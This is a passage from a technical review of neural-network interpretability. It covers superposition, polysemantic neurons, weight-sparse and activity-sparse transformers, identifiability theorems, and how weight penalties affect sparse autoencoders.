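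A harder objection is that each picture came from a Picbreeder network, so a compact, orderly network was guaranteed to exist for it. There may be no such network for a photograph. People had also guided the evolution of the Picbreeder networks, which may have favoured parts that make sense to people. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reports on a version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models made the choices instead of people. Its skull network was less fractured than the trained one, but its weights did not neatly control features such as the eyes and mouth.

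Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that architecture also matters. When they kept the evolved wiring but trained new weights, the neurons were partly orderly. In another experiment, they repeatedly removed neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer and retrained the rest. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its neurons more symmetric. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not produce comparable order. The best depth varied from picture to picture.

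Do and colleagues score a network by adding a fixed amount to each weight in turn and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still shows the same object. That score can depend on how the neurons are scaled. Suppose a ReLU neuron has an incoming weight and a readout weight of 1. Adding 0.1 to either changes the neuron's contribution by 10%. If we rescale the weights to 10 and 0.1, the network still produces the same picture, but adding 0.1 to the first weight now changes the contribution by 1%, and adding it to the second changes it by 100%. An L2 penalty could therefore change the score just by balancing the weights, without making the neurons any easier to read.

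### How much the task contributes

The readable structure in modular addition comes from the task, and an L2 penalty can help by removing the parts of the network that don't use it. If we replaced the addition table with a table of random answers, the penalty would still favour small weights and might even select a single representation. But there would be no rule for a person to find, and the best explanation of the network might be almost as long as the table.

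The shape and colour example supports the same view. When the penalty includes the biases, it favours neurons for single properties over neurons for single objects, which helps readability. But under the same kind of penalty, adding one output for a combination of the properties can destroy the shared directions.

Before examining the networks, the researchers also knew the rule for modular addition, the labels for shape and colour, and what a skull looks like. The networks were small enough to examine almost completely, but Nanda and colleagues say their analysis still took significant manual effort. They also say their measures of progress are specific to small networks on one task. Nobody has a list of the properties to look for in a large language model, which may represent more properties than it has neurons.

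Analysts may sometimes be able to work out from the data what to look for in a network. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives the waves used in modular addition from the statistics of the task, without assuming them. This lets an analyst predict the representation before examining the network. But the derivation relies on the regular algebra of modular addition, and most of what language models learn has no known structure of that kind.

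## More features than neurons

A layer of 100 neurons can have at most 100 directions at right angles to each other. If the data contain 1,000 useful features, the network can ignore 900 of them, or it can represent more than 100 along overlapping directions. Researchers call this superposition. For years it was the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. Weight decay can reduce superposition in a simple model, but mostly by making the model represent fewer features.

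### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and co-authors introduced the standard toy model in 2022 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for interpretability research. The input is a list of feature values, most of them zero on any one example. Each feature $i$ has a vector $w_i$ in a smaller hidden layer, and the network has to reproduce its input using the same vectors for both steps:

$$h=\sum_j x_jw_j,\qquad y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot h+b_i).$$

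*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with three features, two dimensions and no biases. The three vectors have length 1 and point 120° apart, so each pair has an inner product of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the readout before the ReLU is (1, −0.5, −0.5). The ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, which gives the correct output, (1, 0, 0). If two features are active at 1, each comes out as 0.5. If all three are active at 1, their vectors cancel, and no readout could distinguish this input from one with no active features.

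The table compares this triangle with two other codes. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the others.

| Code | Average squared error | Error at $p=0.1$ | Sum of squared lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features at right angles, the third dropped | $p$ | 0.1 | 2 |
| Two features in opposite directions, the third at right angles to both | $2p^2$ | 0.02 | 3 |
| Triangle | $1.5p^2+1.5p^3$ | 0.0165 | 3 |

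Sharing works well for rare features because they seldom occur together. When each feature is active more than half the time, dropping one feature gives the lowest error of the three codes.

An L2 penalty favours dropping a feature, since the remaining vectors have a smaller sum of squares. Suppose we add $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times that sum to the loss, then shorten each code's vectors to minimise the total. With $p=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.2$, both shared codes have a lower total loss than the code that drops a feature. With $\lambda=0.3$, dropping a feature is best, but the other two features are then reconstructed at only a quarter of their true strength.

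When features differ in frequency, the penalty removes the rare ones first, as it does in two-layer linear networks. With $\lambda=0.04$, a feature with its own dimension keeps 90% of its strength if active in 10% of examples, but disappears if active in only 1%.

The hidden layer here is linear, so the penalty again leaves it free to rotate, and the neurons need not line up with any feature. The RSM is also a poor guide to the task, because it gives negative similarities between three features that are independent. Some overlap is unavoidable when all three feature vectors have length 1. For $d$ vectors of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of $d(d-m)/m$ on the sum of the squared inner products over all ordered pairs of distinct vectors. For three vectors in two dimensions the bound is 1.5, which the triangle attains.

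Superposition can also make features hard to detect with a linear probe, a common research tool that estimates a feature as a weighted sum of neurons. If two independent and equally frequent features share one dimension in opposite directions, a linear probe can explain at most half the variance of either one, however rare they are. A readout with a ReLU approaches perfect recovery as the features become rarer. A weak result from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing.

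### Weight decay as a control on superposition

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used weight decay to adjust the amount of superposition in larger versions of the toy model. One set of experiments had 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. Some features were much more common than others, as some words are in a language, and each example had one active feature on average.

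They trained the networks with a modified AdamW that also allowed negative weight decay. Negative values pushed each vector toward length 1, so they imposed a different kind of constraint rather than a weaker decay.

After training, the lengths of the feature vectors clustered near 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues therefore counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 1/2, and measured superposition by the share of features that passed:

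$$\phi_{1/2}=\frac{\text{number of features with }\lVert w_i\rVert>\tfrac12}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of features. With small or negative decay, the share could get close to 1. With strong positive decay, it fell to roughly $m/n$, so the network represented only about as many features as it had dimensions. The pattern held for a range of feature frequencies. This is good evidence that weight decay can control superposition in the toy model, though AdamW's decay is not an L2 penalty.

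Among models with the same number of dimensions, those with more superposition had lower error. Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging superposition in language models to get better performance from smaller ones, whereas someone trying to make a network interpretable would want less of it.

Liu and colleagues also looked for superposition in four families of published language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the model's final weight matrix as the feature's vector. These models have tens of thousands of tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions in the settings they describe. The lengths and overlaps of the vectors indicated strong superposition, and the average squared overlap was roughly $1/m$, as the toy model predicts.

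Random directions would have the same average overlap, so that figure shows crowding rather than a careful arrangement. The size-dependent part of the models' error also fell almost in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, with a fitted exponent of 0.91. Shi and colleagues accept that superposition and model size are empirically connected but consider the mechanism unsettled.

Liu and colleagues expect weight decay to suppress superposition in language models too, but they did not test this. In the toy model, a decay of 0.1 was enough for weak superposition, but this setting is common in language models and clearly doesn't have the same effect there. They suggest that the usual language-model loss may encourage superposition, because even an unimportant token benefits from a vector that points away from the others.

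### What disappears with the overlap

The toy model illustrates how much a cleaner code can leave out. Suppose there are 1,000 features with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and one feature is active per example on average. If a network with 39 dimensions keeps only the 39 most common features, the rarest one it keeps occurs about once in 290 examples. The other 961 features are each rarer than that, but together they account for 43% of all feature occurrences.

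If a feature's vector has shrunk to zero, the toy network cannot respond to that feature, so someone who reads only the remaining features misses nothing about what the network does. The loss matters more to someone who wants to use the network's representation to detect something rare, such as an unusual kind of fraud, because there would be no direction to monitor.

The count $\phi_{1/2}$ can also miss features that the penalty has weakened but not removed. A vector of length 0.4 falls below the threshold of 1/2, yet without biases or interference the network would still output its feature at 16% of its true strength. An interpreter who treated $\phi_{1/2}$ as a complete count could overlook many such small influences.

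### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

A neuron can respond to several features even if the layer has enough neurons for all of them. This happens in a rotated linear code, for example. Lecomte and co-authors described another case in 2024, which Shi and colleagues call "incidental polysemanticity". The starting weights may happen to put several features closest to the same neuron, and a penalty that encourages sparse activity, or noise during training, can then keep them there. Lecomte and co-authors established this in simplified models and observed it in trained ones.

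If 1,000 features were each assigned to one of 1,000 neurons at random, about 63% of the features would share a neuron with at least one other. With 10,000 neurons, about 10% still would. Real training doesn't assign features at random like this, but the example shows why having enough neurons doesn't guarantee one feature per neuron.

An L2 penalty can itself favour overlap when features are correlated. Suppose two features in the toy model always occur together, each with a value of 1, and the layer has room for both. Giving them separate directions requires two vectors of length 1, whose squares sum to 2. If they share a direction, each vector needs a length of only 0.71:

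$$w_1\cdot(w_1+w_2)=0.5+0.5=1 .$$

Both outputs are still exact, and the squares sum to 1. The shared code has a lower L2 penalty, but a person looking at the hidden layer could not tell the two features apart. According to Shi and colleagues, Prieto and co-authors found a related effect in toy models trained with weight decay or too few dimensions, where correlated features formed clusters and circles because their overlap helped with reconstruction. Some of these shapes resemble structures reported in language models. So the claim that weight decay reduces superposition depends on the features being roughly independent, as they are in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

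### Neurons in large models

Elhage and co-authors warned from the start that it was unclear which of their results would generalise to real networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition, including some that Cammarata had helped to produce. For example, a well-known neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes.

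Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, taken separately) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. On this view, many neurons that look polysemantic have expanded from one job to related ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

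These percentages depend on what counts as "one job", as Cammarata acknowledges. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the definition too loose and still considers several of the examples polysemantic. The improvement over time is also hard to measure. In 2023 Cammarata's team at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Cammarata has since found that about 70% of a sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Both figures are for the same model, so the difference must come from the tools and the standard applied, not from training.

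Other studies from 2026 support the narrower claim that neurons are more readable than many researchers had assumed:

- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of neurons were enough to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, as opposed to random text. Some neurons were still genuinely polysemantic.
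- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to re-express a model's activity.
- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about a Gospel, but in both cases it adds the name "John".

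None of this evidence shows that an L2 penalty made the neurons interpretable. Cammarata mainly credits better tools and changes in architecture. Architectural improvements to InceptionV1, with the same size and training data, raised the share of interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata's list of reasons why a neuron may look polysemantic, quoted by thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, includes bad tools, bad explanations, bad learning, related offshoots and superposition. Weight decay could at most fall under bad learning, which Cammarata attributes to architecture, training data "or something else". Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers only after the models had finished training, so their tests cannot show which part of training made the neurons interpretable.

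Readable neurons don't rule out superposition either. Shi and colleagues define superposition by the geometry of feature directions and by whether a decoder can recover the features, neither of which can be determined from a list of neuron labels. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still treats neurons as polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features depending on context.

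The two sides may partly be describing different places in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in a transformer's token vectors but not in its feedforward (MLP) neurons, because the token vectors need more compression and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. This would fit both sets of measurements, since Liu and colleagues studied the matrix that reads the token vectors, while Cammarata studied feedforward neurons. Most of the superposition would then be in the token vectors, and an L2 penalty does not make their individual coordinates meaningful.

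## Constraints that do more than an L2 penalty

An L2 penalty cannot give single neurons a meaning in a linear hidden layer because rotating the layer does not change the penalty. Constraints that depend on the neuron axes can give neurons a meaning, as unequal penalties and nonnegative activity do in some networks. Noise in the weights fixes the RSM but still allows any rotation. Researchers have also tried limiting the number of weights, limiting how many features each task uses, relying on the data and labels, and penalising the tool they use to read the network.

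### Sparse weights

An L1 penalty changes when a hidden layer rotates. So does an L0 constraint, which limits how many weights are nonzero. The two-item task shows both effects:

| Hidden layer | Sum of squares (L2) | Sum of absolute values (L1) | Nonzero weights (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per item | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 10 | 8.49 | 8 |

The L1 sum at an angle $\theta$ is $6(|\cos\theta|+|\sin\theta|)$, which is lowest when each neuron responds to one item. The L0 count changes more abruptly, since rotating even one degree from there makes all eight weights nonzero.

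Unlike an L2 penalty, a sparsity constraint also discourages duplicate neurons. Suppose a ReLU neuron has one incoming weight and one readout weight, both 1. Splitting it into two half-strength copies leaves the sum of squares at 2 but raises the L1 sum from 2 to 2.83 and the number of nonzero weights from 2 to 4.

But sparse weights don't always determine the RSM, even in a two-layer linear network. Suppose the task is to turn the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ into the outputs $x_1+x_2$ and $x_2$. The network can do the addition in the first layer or in the second, and either way it needs five nonzero weights, the fewest possible. The hidden representations of (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.71 if the first layer does the addition and 0 if the second does. An L2 penalty always gives 0.41. In this example, sparsity makes each neuron compute something simple but doesn't fix the RSM,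 whereas the L2 penalty fixes the RSM but lets the neurons rotate freely. The L0 count also ignores the size of the weights, so rescaling a ReLU neuron changes the RSM without changing the count.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI applied an L0 constraint to small language models for Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). An L0 count has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so after each AdamW update they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The models started dense and usually became sparser over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Training also included a weight decay of 0.1 and a mild limit on activity, so weight sparsity was not the only constraint.

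To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quote. For each task, they used a pruning algorithm to search for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with the rest of the model held fixed at its average activity. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit from the full model made the model much worse at that task.

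The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (neurons or single channels that a layer reads or writes) and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and the sign of a second neuron's value shows whether the mark is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. A person can check every step of this explanation.

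The best evidence that the researchers understood a circuit is that their explanation of it predicted a new failure, which is a harder test than reproducing known behaviour. The circuit tracks whether a list is nested inside another list. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a later head uses a high average as a sign of nesting. If this explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause a mistake. It did so in the full model, and similarly capable dense models were also vulnerable.

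The researchers chose these circuits partly because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

Making a model of fixed size sparser shrank its circuits but worsened its predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, largely because current chips multiply dense blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) lists the same two obstacles.

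Gao and colleagues therefore doubt that weight-sparse models will ever match the most capable dense ones. They instead trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change over the bridges to the dense model, it became much more likely to output the other quotation mark. A second example worked less well, and they call these results preliminary.

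### Circuits the full network may not use

A pruning algorithm can find a small circuit that does a task even if the full network does the task differently. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. Drori then ran the pruning algorithm on a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing between "she" and "he". The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the algorithm probably assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

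Another task used sentences about two people in which the final pronoun refers to the first. Drori pruned with sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it did not depend on this shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 met the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely on same-gender sentences. Someone who trusted such a circuit would wrongly predict that the full model fails on them too.

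Normalisation explains part of the problem. Pruning reduces the total activity, and the final normalisation layer scales the remaining activity back up, so a weak signal can become a confident answer. When Drori held the scale at its original value, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

Drori set the activity of removed nodes to zero instead of its average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The results are evidence against this way of finding circuits, not against sparse training.

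Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided having to choose a circuit by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program to identify those places from the nearby tokens. The program passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only in the places it identified undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid no more than 25%.

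| Model | Nonzero weights that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the most informative comparison because they share an architecture and training data. The comparison suggests that sparsity makes individual weights easier to explain, although the programs for about 90% of the nonzero weights in the sparse model still failed. Some may have failed because they could not easily express meaning or distant context. A program that passes shows when a weight matters but not what the weight does.

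### Sparse activity

Limiting how many neurons are active is another way to simplify a network. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories. Each feedforward layer had 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active could affect the output for each token.

A language model described each neuron from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to guess whether the neuron would be active in new passages. The average accuracy was 87% for the sparse model and 61% for a dense model with the same loss; random guessing would give 50%. A dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached only 67%, so most of the improvement came from the limit on activity rather than the extra neurons. The researchers also found circuits of at most 50 neurons behind 14 of the 15 individual predictions they examined, with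 a median of 12 neurons.

The sparse model needed eight times as many feedforward neurons as the dense model with the same loss. All 35 models used the same random seed, so the experiment does not show whether a different seed would produce the same neurons. High readability scores support the fourth premise of the argument for L2 penalties, that a person can read the representation, but not the first, that the constraint selects only one representation.

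*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes a related approach, making attention sparse after ordinary training, because even a simple task can involve hundreds of interacting attention heads and feedforward layers.

### Sparse use of features across tasks

The constraint with the strongest uniqueness theorem applies to a network that learns many tasks at once. The tasks share a set of features, and each task has its own linear readout, or head. As in a two-layer linear network, mixing the features with any invertible matrix leaves the outputs unchanged if the heads apply the inverse.

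Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, removed this freedom by assuming that each task needs only a few features. Suppose one task is to report an object's size and another its brightness. Each task's head uses one feature if the features are size and brightness, but needs both features if they are the sum and difference of size and brightness. Requiring the heads to be as sparse as the true ones therefore rules out the sum and difference.

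They proved that, under certain conditions, any representation that fits the tasks perfectly with such sparse heads must match the true features up to reordering and rescaling. The factors behind the data may be correlated, which many other theorems of this kind do not allow. But the proof assumes infinitely many tasks, and the tasks must differ in two important ways:

- For every feature, the tasks that do not use it must together use all the others. Suppose some tasks use size alone and the rest use both size and brightness. The features "size" and "size plus brightness" then allow equally sparse heads, so the network need not represent brightness by itself.
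- Tasks that use the same features must combine them in varied ways. If size and brightness only ever appeared as their sum, a single feature for the sum could replace both.

Finding the sparsest heads exactly is too hard in practice, so Lachapelle and colleagues used a group-lasso penalty, which pushes all of a task's weights on an unneeded feature to zero together. The features also need normalisation, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by making the features larger and the head weights smaller.

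They tested the method on images of simple 3D shapes, with tasks that each depended on a few known factors, and compared its sparse penalty with an L2 penalty on the heads. Both penalties recovered the factors up to a linear map unless the penalty was very strong. With the sparse penalty, single features also matched single factors at some penalty strengths, even when the factors were highly correlated. The L2 penalty leaves the features free to rotate, so a separate method was needed to unmix them, and it worked poorly when the factors were correlated.

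The strength of the sparse penalty is hard to choose because accuracy on new examples does not show whether the features are mixed. Lachapelle and colleagues also tried sparse heads on a standard set of photographs and could leave out some features without losing accuracy. Nobody knows the true factors behind those photographs, so the experiment tested performance but could not test whether the features recovered those factors.

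### What data and labels can fix

Ordinary classification can fix a representation up to a linear map without any penalty. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved this for a large family of models that predict labels. The main idea is short. Suppose a classifier gives label $y$ a probability proportional to $e^{w_y\cdot f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the last hidden representation and $w_y$ holds the readout weights for that label. Comparing label $y$ with a reference label 0 gives

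$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(0\mid x)}=(w_y-w_0)\cdot f(x).$$

If a second network with representation $f'$ gives the same probabilities for every input, the right-hand sides must match. Collecting enough of these equations into matrices $A$ and $A'$ gives

$$Af(x)=A'f'(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad f(x)=A^{-1}A'f'(x).$$

The last step requires $A$ to be invertible, so a layer with 512 neurons needs at least 513 labels whose readout weights differ in 512 independent directions. A language model has enough tokens for this, but a classifier with ten labels has too few. Two trained networks also rarely give exactly the same probabilities, and the pairs that Nelson and colleagues compared still differed after the best linear map.

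When the result applies, penalizing the hidden activity and readout weights would reduce the remaining freedom to a rotation, by the same algebra as in two-layer linear networks.

These equations relate two networks to each other but not to the world. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) also assumes that each example comes from a vector $z$ of true factors on a sphere, and that the vectors for each class $c$ cluster around a central direction $v_c$. The probability of $z$ within a class is proportional to $e^{\kappa v_c\cdot z}$, where a larger $\kappa$ means a tighter cluster. If the classes are equally common, the ideal classifier gives class $c$ a probability proportional to $e^{\kappa v_c\cdot z}$. This has the same form as the network's probabilities, with the true factors in place of the hidden representation,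 so the same algebra makes the hidden representation a linear function of the true factors.

The theorem also requires enough classes in sufficiently varied directions, a different input for every combination of factors, and training that reaches a global minimum. In simulations with 100 classes, Reizinger and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the true factors a linear map could recover:

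| Simulated data | Variance recovered |
|---|---|
| 5 factors | 99.8% |
| 10 factors | 97.2% |
| 20 factors | 82.1% |
| 5 factors, much tighter clusters ($\kappa=50$) | 65.5% |
| 5 factors, clusters of the wrong shape (Laplace) | 85.4% |

The drop at 20 factors matters because real images have many more, although the researchers regard it as a practical problem of scale, not a failure of the theorem. In photographs of a robot arm holding objects, the correlation between an object's true position and the position predicted from an image classifier's hidden layer was 0.83 horizontally and 0.71 vertically. In ordinary photographs, most human-labelled properties were recoverable better than chance. Some, such as unusual brightness, were also recoverable from the raw pixels or an untrained network, so training is not what made those recoverable.

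Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that separating the factors from unlabelled data is impossible without assumptions about both the models and the data. For example, suppose size and brightness are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. Their sum and difference, suitably scaled, are also independent and follow the same bell curves. Both pairs can produce exactly the same data, so no amount of data could show which pair is real. Keeping the weights small would not identify the real pair either, because the network would still need some reason to treat one pair as simpler.

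*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) proposes combining the two kinds of constraint. Classification fixes the representation up to a linear map. If only a few factors are present in each input, sparse coding can then separate them, up to their order. This can work even with more factors than neurons, provided the factors are sparse enough.

Few studies have directly tested whether people can read sparse codes. Two of them used a word-intrusion test, in which a person sees several words that score highly on one dimension of a code, plus one that doesn't belong, and tries to pick out the intruder. In a 2015 study, people were right 57% of the time with ordinary word vectors and 71% with sparse versions. In a 2012 study, making the vectors both sparse and nonnegative raised the score from 46% to 92%. Both studies used vectors for single words, so the results may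 not carry over to the hidden layers of large language models.

### Weight penalties on sparse autoencoders

Researchers often apply sparse coding to an already trained model. They use sparse autoencoders, which have a large dictionary of features but let only a few be active at once. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the resulting description of those weights depends on the dictionary.

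Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty on activity were more consistent across seeds than those that keep a fixed number of features active. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features an autoencoder learns are a useful way to break up the model's activity rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

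In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) penalised the autoencoder's weights to make the dictionaries more consistent. On images of handwritten digits, the share of surviving features that appeared across seeds rose from 1.7% to 14.1% with an L1 penalty and to 22.5% with an L2 penalty. An L2 penalty can help here because the limit on active features already rules out most rotations.

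They then applied the L2 penalty to autoencoders for Pythia-70M. The table gives results for dictionaries with 40 features active at a time. "Steering" means adding a feature's direction to the model's activity and having another language model judge whether the text moves toward the feature's supposed meaning.

| | No weight penalty | L2 weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving features | 16,384 | 1,699 |
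| Surviving features shared across three seeds | Under 2% | About 35% |
| Sampled features with a valid explanation | 300 of 300 | 185 of 300 |
| Successful steering, among explained features | 6.3% | 13.0% |

The percentages make the improvement look larger than it is. The penalty removed about 90% of the features, so the percentage shared across seeds rose much more than the number shared, which went from at most about 330 to roughly 600. The steering figure leaves out the 115 features that had no valid explanation. If we count them as failures, the success rate with the penalty is 8.0%, not much above 6.3%. The features with explanations were no easier to describe on average than those in the original dictionary.

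Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not compare the result with an unpenalised dictionary of the same size.

Even a perfectly consistent dictionary might not match the features that a network computes with. Korznikov and colleagues could test this because their sparse model's neurons provide a known set of features. They gave a sparse autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features, but the average cosine similarity between each neuron's output direction and the closest dictionary direction was only 0.47. A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output, reached 0.71. In this case, training the tool to reproduce the layer's computation rather than only its activity brought it closer to the real neurons.

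### Comparing the constraints

The table includes the constraints from earlier sections. Where no theorem establishes uniqueness, the second column gives the experimental result.

| Constraint | What it fixes | What it leaves free | Largest network tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal L2 penalties | Each neuron, in linear autoencoders | Signs | Linear autoencoders | Very slow training as neurons are added |
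| Nonnegative activity, with activity and weight penalties | One factor per neuron, if the factors' extreme values combine freely enough | Order and number of neurons per factor | ReLU networks with several hidden layers | Depends on factors that are usually unknown |
| Noise in the weights | The RSM, in two-layer linear networks | Rotation of the neurons | ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons | Higher error while the noise is present |
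| Sparse weights (L0) | Circuits about 16 times smaller; no uniqueness theorem | Scale of neurons, and ties between equally sparse networks | Transformers with tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Sparse activity | More readable neurons; no uniqueness theorem | Possibly a different set of neurons in each run | Five-layer transformer | Eight times as many feedforward neurons |
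| Group-sparse task heads | Features, if the tasks vary enough | Order and scale | Image networks, with recovery tested only on simple shapes | Many labelled tasks that each need few features |
| Classification labels | The last hidden layer, if there are enough varied labels | Any invertible linear map | Standard image classifiers such as ResNet-50 | Many labels and nearly ideal training |
| L2 penalty on a sparse autoencoder | About 35% of surviving features across seeds | The other 65% | Autoencoder for Pythia-70M | About 90% of the dictionary |
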